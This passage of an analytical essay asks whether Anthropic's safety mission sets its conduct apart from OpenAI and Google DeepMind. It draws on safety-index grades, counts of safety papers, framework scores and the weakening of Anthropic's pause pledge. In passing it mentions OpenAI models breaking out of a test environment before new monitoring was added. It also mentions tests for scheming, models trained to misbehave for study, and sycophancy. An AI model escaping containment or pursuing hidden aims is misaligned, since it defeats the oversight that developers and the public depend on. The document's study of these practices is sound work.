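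| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | 0 | 0.35 |

The six leads for Summer 2026 average 0.525, close to the 0.515 calculated from the exact overall scores, so the errors from using letter grades roughly cancel out, though they could still matter in any one domain. The institute seems to round grades down. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the scorecard, although a C+ begins at 2.3, and a C+ in the report's text. A letter grade can therefore understate a score by 0.3 or 0.4 of a point.

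Anthropic's largest lead is in governance, but that domain partly measures the mission itself. One of the domain's four indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The trust that can appoint most of its board has no financial stake in the company. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation, while Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company. Counting these structures as evidence that a safety mission improves conduct would be circular. Without the governance domain, Anthropic's average lead falls from 0.525 to 0.40.

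The other three governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points of good practice, and the averages were close, at 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. Anthropic got full marks on every point specific to AI safety, such as protecting staff who report a breach of the safety framework. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while Anthropic got zero on both. Anthropic's policy is thus strongest on AI safety, the subject of its mission, and weaker on ordinary complaint handling. Some of its zeros may only reflect missing information, because Anthropic has a broader internal policy that it has not published.

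The policies are so close in quality that the rest of the governance lead probably comes from openness and track record. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. The institute found no public case of retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025, whereas OpenAI, citing sexual discrimination, had dismissed an executive who opposed a planned erotica feature. Several Google employees had also brought retaliation claims, though a judge dismissed at least one. Anthropic is much smaller than Google, so one would expect fewer cases there anyway.

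Size may also help explain Anthropic's lead of 0.7 on current harms. Reviewers praised Anthropic's benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance, but OpenAI did well on benchmarks too. They marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits linking their products to self-harm and deaths. ChatGPT has a far larger consumer audience than Claude, so OpenAI would face more such lawsuits even if both companies took equal care.

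In information sharing, the three companies barely differ on five of the ten indicators. All three reported to the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and answered the institute's survey. None of their leaders endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic's lead therefore depends on the other five indicators. It publishes system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave, while OpenAI publishes only a specification and Google DeepMind publishes neither. Anthropic also has procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities, whereas OpenAI told the institute it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

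Another of those five indicators measures how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders warn of catastrophe. A developer that brands itself as focused on safety will do well on this almost by definition, so a good grade, as with legal structure, partly reflects its stated mission.

Reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed, though one said the company had undermined frameworks across the industry by retreating from its pause pledge. All four indicators in this domain concern risk management as the published document describes it. A company can therefore improve its grade by adding detail while weakening a promise. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- in the first edition published after it weakened the pledge.

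Anthropic has its lowest grade in existential safety, the domain closest to its stated purpose, and its lead there is only 0.15. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three companies, but placed them above the others because of their research records and support for outside researchers. One reviewer described Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

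This grade does not show that Anthropic does little research, because the domain also covers strategy and the controls on models that a company uses internally, and some reviewers objected to the kind of research that developers do. One argued at length that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

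Anthropic doesn't clearly stand out in its support for outside researchers either. It runs a four-month fellowship with funding and mentors, and usually gives approved safety researchers $1,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 of free access and has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research. The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, but found no grant programme for outside safety research at the other six companies.

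All three companies have a C+ in risk assessment, but OpenAI has the highest unrounded score. Two reviewers considered its coverage of risks the broadest, and the institute praised the variety of its work with outside testers. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims, but others noted that the company had no independent audit and little outside testing. A weakness at OpenAI was that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

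### Conduct inside and outside the index

The index covers the seven dimensions of the hypothesis very unevenly. Four indicators concern safety frameworks, two concern research and support for it, and most of the risk assessment domain concerns evaluations. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in information sharing, and military use, which the institute added only in this edition, is one of nine in current harms. No indicator covers release pace or capital raising, so a company could rank first overall while releasing models as quickly and raising money as aggressively as any rival.

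The index is therefore a reasonable test of whether Anthropic does better on research, frameworks and disclosure, but a poor test of whether it is ordinary in other respects. If the institute had graded release pace, lobbying, military work and fundraising as separate domains, Anthropic's overall lead might have been much smaller, or larger.

Where the index does cover these other kinds of conduct, the grades obscure them. Reviewers singled out Anthropic for criticism over its military work, yet its grade for current harms rose from C+ to B- in the edition that introduced the indicator. In information sharing, they viewed Anthropic's engagement with regulation more favourably than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Lobbying therefore adds to Anthropic's lead in a domain that otherwise consists largely of disclosure, even though the hypothesis predicts that Anthropic will look ordinary on lobbying.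 The grading scale also combines disclosure with lobbying, since an A requires both detailed disclosure and public support for stronger standards.

The results give the hypothesis mixed support, even on research, frameworks and disclosure. Anthropic leads by about 0.6 in information sharing and safety frameworks, which fits the hypothesis. But OpenAI does as well as Anthropic or slightly better, at least by letter grade, in risk assessment and existential safety, which contain most of the evidence on evaluations and research.

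### Reliability of the grades

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed. Each reviewer has considerable influence because not all of them graded every domain. If four people graded a domain, one of them could move a company's score by 0.25 by changing a grade by a full letter. Reviewers also chose their own weights, so two of them could give the same grade for different reasons. They knew which company they were grading, and Anthropic's reputation for safety may have led them to give it the benefit of the doubt or to expect more of it.

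The evidence is mostly what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A company that discloses more gives reviewers more to credit in every domain, so a difference in disclosure can look like a difference in practice. Disclosure also exposes a company to criticism, but on some measures, such as those for whistleblowing policies, missing information automatically scores zero.

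The survey raises the same problem. The five companies that answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) have the five highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may improve a company's grades, both by filling gaps in the public record and because participation is one of the 37 indicators. But neither explanation can account for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because all three answered.

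The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also does policy advocacy in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. Low grades for the whole industry help its case for binding rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative. The institute's advocacy is a reason to be cautious about how low the grades are, but less so about their order.

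The institute also scores companies on whether they endorse its own statement against superintelligence. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's has signed it, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing, so the reviewers cannot have given the signature much weight. A potentially more serious conflict is that Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's earliest backers, co-founded the institute. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and these reviewers assign the grades, but its staff select the indicators and assemble the evidence.

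The top three companies kept their order. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, and none of these scores changed by more than 0.07 between editions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth in the earlier edition. Cumming (2025) announced that edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* and said that the top performers were widening their lead. Their average lead over the same five companies has since grown from 1.3 points to 1.5. The stable order at the top is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems, because 35 of the 37 indicators and most of the reviewers were the same in both editions, and a panel with a consistent bias would also produce a consistent ranking.

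Anthropic's lead within each domain is less stable. Governance, current harms and information sharing were its three strongest domains in both editions, but its lead in information sharing halved as its own grade slipped and Google DeepMind's rose from C to B-. Rivals may be copying Anthropic's openness, as one would expect with a peripheral practice. Anthropic's lead on safety frameworks grew from zero to 0.55 points because its grade rose one step, from C+ to B-, and Google DeepMind's fell one, from C+ to C. The institute seems to round down, so changes of a few hundredths of a point could have moved both grades. A half-point lead in one domain of one edition therefore deserves little weight.

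## Counts of published safety research

Anthropic justifies building frontier models largely by the safety research they make possible, so its publications are a natural place to look for an effect of its mission. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, listed the safety research they had published since 2023. The Future of Life Institute has extended the list to 31 May 2026 for its index and searched for work by five more companies.

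| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 |

The list has no entries for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

To qualify, research must plausibly help avert large-scale harm, either from people misusing AI or from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. This covers interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot easily check), and *model organisms* (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour). The list excludes system cards, research aimed at capabilities, and papers on hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

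Stein-Perlman admitted deciding borderline cases somewhat inconsistently, and mostly ignored papers that companies wrote with outside researchers. The list also misses work that companies never write up. Z.ai has no entries, although the institute credits it with some safety research built into its products.

The top three companies produced 114 of the 127 entries, or 90%. As with the expert grades, the gap between these three and everyone else is much wider than Anthropic's lead over its closest rivals.

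That lead depends entirely on 2025. Without that year, Google DeepMind would lead with 31 entries, followed by Anthropic with 26 and OpenAI with 19. The 2025 result could also be partly due to chance. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published at the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 9 would occur about 6% of the time.

The compiler also changed in mid-2025. Stein-Perlman's records stop in July, and the institute's staff chose everything after that. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrank to one paper in the first five months of 2026. Anthropic may have published less relative to Google DeepMind, or the new compilers may have used different criteria for what counts as safety research. Five months is also a short period for comparing counts this small.

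Google DeepMind's decline from 13 papers in 2023 to nine in 2025 may reflect a change in how much of its research it publishes more than a change in how much it does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a particularly steep fall in the company's public research on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, and cited reporting that the company might be withholding work for competitive reasons.

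A count of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019 ranks the companies differently, with Google DeepMind's staff on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. That count includes papers led by outsiders and omits reports that companies publish only on their own websites. Anthropic's first place therefore depends partly on which kinds of publication one counts.

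### Adjusting for size

Raw counts favour large companies. Dividing each company's papers by its staff or research spending would be fairer, but companies are reluctant to give those figures. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff worked on safety research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers. Z.ai reported that more than ten people work on product safety.

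Anthropic published 20 papers in 2025 and OpenAI published nine, so Anthropic would lose its lead in papers per employee only if it had at least 20/9, or about 2.2, times as many staff as OpenAI. If it had half as many staff, it would have published about 4.4 times as many papers per employee. Adjusting for size improves Anthropic's standing relative to any larger company.

Adjusting for headcount could also make Anthropic's own trend look worse. Its annual count nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, but if its workforce more than tripled over the same period, its safety output per employee fell. Hiring a large sales force could cause such a fall even if its researchers did no less work.

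Another measure is the share of a company's research that concerns safety. Strauss and colleagues counted the generative AI papers each company published from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing credit for joint papers according to the number of authors. The totals were 62 for Anthropic, 64 for OpenAI and 969 for Google DeepMind, including the rest of Google. Dividing the safety papers of 2023 and 2024 by these totals gives 18/62, or 29%, for Anthropic, 22% for OpenAI and 2.5% for Google DeepMind. These aren't true shares, because the two counts cover different periods and treat joint papers differently. Google DeepMind published the most safety papers in those two years, but its percentage is too far below the other two for those differences to explain.

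*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the share of each lab's research that was about safety. A language model judged this from the titles of 86 posts on Anthropic's blog, 59 on OpenAI's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Anthropic's share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The analysis concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent work might rank it level with OpenAI.

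Anthropic's share could fall even as it published more safety papers, if its other publications grew faster. The company now has popular products to write about, as the analysis acknowledged. Titles are also weak evidence of what papers contain, and a blog post can represent anywhere from a week to a year of work. Still, one would expect a falling share if the company had kept its research programme but expanded its commercial work faster.

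### Quality and influence

Stein-Perlman had hoped safety researchers would score the papers, but gave up because scorers seemed too hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) credited Anthropic with "world-leading alignment research", which is an informed opinion but not a measurement.

Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Google DeepMind, each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the six leading American universities in the study. However, their data omitted the citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which they put at 13,000. Anthropic's papers on all subjects had 8,127 citations in total. Including the missing paper would put OpenAI well ahead, so citations are a poor way to rank the two companies.

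### What companies study

A common objection to counting safety research at all is that some of it makes models more capable. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better ways of training models on human feedback. Researchers first developed this kind of training as a safety technique, but it also makes models respond more helpfully. Delaney and colleagues saw no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

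Work on human feedback makes models more useful, so a company without a safety mission would also have good reason to do it. Critics of the industry add that this work speeds up the AI race. One reply is that companies under competitive pressure will not adopt a safety method that makes their models worse, so the useful methods are the ones most likely to protect anyone. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but work on human feedback is still weak evidence of a safety mission.

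Interpretability (24% of the papers) and tests for dangerous capabilities (11%) are better evidence, because neither improves a product as directly. Delaney and colleagues also looked for topics that companies had little reason to pursue, considering reputation, regulation and usefulness but deliberately leaving out the companies' values. The three they named were model organisms (one paper), designing systems to be safe from the start (two papers), and the risks of AI systems interacting with one another (no papers).

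The forecast for model organisms research now looks too pessimistic. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all offering to mentor outside researchers on the subject. Either the commercial incentives were stronger than they seemed, or people at these companies pursued the work for other reasons. Since all three companies took it up, the work is better evidence of what they have in common than of anything particular to Anthropic.

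Strauss and colleagues were more worried about what companies leave out. They used a broader definition of safety research, which included the reliability of products already in use. They found that companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of papers from universities. Six corporate papers concerned effects on people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

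The difference between 4% and 6% is modest, but companies and universities differed more in their choice of topics. Companies published about 1,500 papers, 24 of them on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors. Universities published about 3,600, with 28 on accuracy. Companies were thus roughly twice as likely to study faults that paying customers notice, but only about a third as likely to study misinformation, which mostly harms other people. One would expect this if safety were a selling point. The numbers are small, though, and come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts.

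Strauss and colleagues blamed both commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk, which directs attention to the model and to future catastrophes. On their account, a safety mission influences research partly by drawing it away from harms that are already happening. They criticised Anthropic in particular for documenting real misuse of Claude, including recruitment fraud and political influence operations, without investing proportionately in research on safeguards for models in use. They also cited its work on *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, as one of the exceptions. Their main figures combine five companies, including Microsoft and Meta, so these figures cannot show whether Anthropic neglects everyday harms more than its rivals do.

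### Support for outside researchers

A company that cared about the progress of safety research, rather than its own reputation, would also help researchers outside the company. Anthropic's most distinctive contribution is its four-month fellowship, but all three leading companies supply mentors to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the MATS streams.

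Anthropic does not lead in funding. Google DeepMind's fund would be the largest regular source if its reported size is correct, but the Future of Life Institute took that figure from a third-party directory of grants. OpenAI has offered $7.5 million for alignment research and another $2 million for independent research on AI and mental health. Its nonprofit foundation has promised much more. It has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion of it due within a year of March 2026. Resilience includes basic safety research, independent testing and industry standards, and the foundation has not said how much each will get. Even 1% of the first $1 billion, or $10 million, would exceed OpenAI's contribution to alignment research.

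Researchers who want to study a model's internal workings need access to its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic reserves deeper access for what it calls "a very limited number" of partners who test models before release, and OpenAI reserves it for trusted outside assessors. Google DeepMind's fund may give recipients access to models and research infrastructure. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral publish their models' weights, and DeepSeek also releases snapshots from partway through training. Three of these four companies have no safety papers on the list, yet they give outside researchers more access to their models than Anthropic does. Publishing weights also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards, so a safety-minded company could have a good reason not to publish them. It could still give vetted researchers more access than they have now.

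### Computing power for safety

A company that gives computing power to safety has less for training and selling models, so the share it gives would be better evidence of sacrifice than the number of safety papers it publishes.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. According to Fortune (2024), the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had not told the team how it would calculate the 20%, or whether it would spread the total evenly over four years or provide most of it in the final year. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

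Some OpenAI staff, however, complained at the time that the team had too much computing power. Both accounts could be true if the team was well supplied compared with other researchers but received far less than OpenAI had promised. Because the promise had no yearly schedule, outsiders could not say that OpenAI was breaking it until much of the period had passed. Although harder to make, a promise of 5% each year with published figures would have been much easier to check.

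In August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence. The added 20% is about a sixth of the new total, and the monitoring checks what models do rather than finding new ways to make them safe.

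In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also said it was strengthening its alignment research, along with monitoring and security. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a shift of resources towards safety, and Mowshowitz quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute". This claim is even harder to check than the 2023 promise because it includes no amount or baseline. To compare OpenAI with Anthropic, outsiders would need both companies to report the share of computing power that goes to safety research, calculated in the same way and separate from the share used to monitor their products.

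## Safety frameworks and kept promises

Developers make most of their specific promises about dangerous models in their safety frameworks. A typical framework names a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The developer tests its models against the threshold and promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model's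 weights.

The weakest part of the policy is the test of whether a model has reached a threshold. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company could have read the same results as showing that its model was below the threshold, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong.

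### Scores for 12 frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0 to 100%. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: which risks a company looks for (identification), how much risk it accepts and how it measures risk (analysis), its safeguards and monitoring (treatment), and who makes and checks the decisions (governance).

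| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
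| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. A typical developer could triple that to 54% by matching the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built over decades.

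Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point only because it scores higher on governance. Across the other three dimensions, Anthropic averages 29% and OpenAI 33%. Part of Anthropic's governance score comes from the trust that can appoint most of the company's board. That trust also helped Anthropic in the AI Safety Index. OpenAI scores far higher for a board committee that oversees risk (90% to Anthropic's 25%) and for a standing group that advises management on safety (90% to 10%).

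Further down the ranking, a company's position has little to do with its mission. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came third, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Google DeepMind came just below Meta. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers. As one explanation, Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

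The grades covered only the documents, so a company could score well and ignore its own framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card after promising to share its evaluation results. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so. Mistral has since told Axios that customers can build their own safety controls into its models because it publishes the weights. That may justify a different kind of framework, but Mistral had still promised to publish one.

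### Promises about process and promises about decisions

Many clauses in a framework describe a process, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months, while a few limit what the company can decide, such as by requiring it to stop training until a safeguard is ready. A company can keep all its promises about process and still release any model it likes.

Anthropic did best on process. Stelling and colleagues gave it 100% for specifying how often it tests its models and 90% for protecting staff who report breaches. It was also the only company to describe in detail a senior post responsible for carrying out the framework. It scored 50% on the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short, the same as OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The other eight companies scored 25% or less.

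| Developer | Promise to halt, as graded by Stelling and colleagues | Allowance for what rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models; weaker wording on models already in use | May lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | "Halt further development" at critical thresholds; nothing on withdrawing a model | May judge its safeguards against rivals' practices |
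| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Counts only dangers that its model would "uniquely enable" |
| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system | None noted |
| Google DeepMind | No clear promise | May use rivals' risks to justify a release |

Despite the equal scores, the companies' commitments differed greatly, since xAI said only that it might act. But Anthropic's pledge was no stronger overall than OpenAI's or Meta's, and it had an exception in case competitors were careless. Anthropic's framework gave the final decision to its chief executive and the holder of that senior post, while OpenAI's gave it to the company's leadership.

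### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models became too capable for its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

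By then Anthropic had loosened many of its specific commitments. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It also dropped a sixfold safety margin and extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, in the same month Anthropic first put that level's safeguards into effect.

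Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic said that testing every three months had left its staff too little time to improve the tests, and it also added new thresholds and internal reports. But the specific rules it removed were the easiest for outsiders to check. Most of its promises about process remained, including the senior post, the channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside review, which covers whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether they made anyone safer.

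Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called it the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that even thieves backed by a powerful state could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports. It can carry out this plan in full without achieving the security it recommends.

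Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have reached the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies when several companies are at a similar level and one is careless or secretive, which is the situation that worries most people. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

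The company said it made the change because ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* also quoted a statement to Business Insider in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

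The difficulty of the safeguards explains why Anthropic would not promise to meet them on a schedule, but not why it dropped its pledge to pause, since such a pledge is meant for when safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's decisive argument was that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic originally made the same argument for building frontier models. A company whose mission requires a place at the frontier would be expected to argue this, but a company worried only about its customers could argue it too.

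Anthropic also said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before keeping it required a large sacrifice. It considered keeping the pledge in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Loose definitions would probably have brought better publicity, so the choice is modest evidence that the company cared what its promises meant.

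People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that readers could easily have understood the policy as binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. If so, the company received credit, and perhaps recruits, for a stronger promise than it had put in writing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting such commitments from any developer.

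### The automated research threshold

The new version soon had its first serious test. A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because of automation. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9). OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is higher, requiring progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months.

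Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision specified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, but the revision also made the threshold harder to reach while Anthropic's models were doing more and more of its research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined Anthropic's August risk report with access to unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic told prospective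 investors it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have reached the threshold.

The old pledge would have made further training depend on whether Anthropic had the necessary safeguards, but under version 3.4, whether it must delay depends largely on what it believes about its rivals. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training. A company can evidently pause without a firm pledge, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes without breaking a promise.

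Anthropic has a better record on the goals in its new safety roadmap that are within its control. In February it set a goal of building a way to find holes in its biological weapons safeguards by January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company described this as a research problem and said it had only moderate confidence in achieving it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported success in October, though the company judged the result itself.

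Anthropic has also allowed outsiders to disagree with it in public. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that an organisation whose practice differs from its policy will avoid such inspection. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

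### Retreat at other developers

Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Google DeepMind had set one threshold for automated research at roughly double the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, and changed it to "substantially accelerating" progress. It also stopped naming the three councils that oversaw its framework, and added a clause letting it justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed many promises from "would" to "may". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, and contrasted this with Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0 of its framework.

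OpenAI's first framework included a programme for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. By the time Stelling and colleagues graded the framework, that programme was gone, but OpenAI still promised to halt development at critical thresholds. Meta's promise to stop also remained. By July 2026, the AI Safety Index reviewers judged that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all retreated from their pledges, and called the changes "moving the goalposts". Some of the weakening they had in mind may date from before 2026. Meta retreated even as its framework became more detailed.

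Anthropic was the first to publish a framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic does not seem to have kept its promises longer than its rivals did once they became inconvenient. OpenAI and Meta still had pledges as strong as Anthropic's in 2025, and Anthropic already had an exception that applied if rivals were careless when Google DeepMind added one. Anthropic changed its pledge much as the others did and differed mainly in explaining why, which is much easier for a company than pausing development.

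Anthropic's early lead may still have mattered. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own success, but frameworks could plausibly have spread this way. Anthropic's example can also weaken commitments, because a rival that wants to abandon a pledge can now point out that the company best known for safety has done so.

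### Promises to the White House

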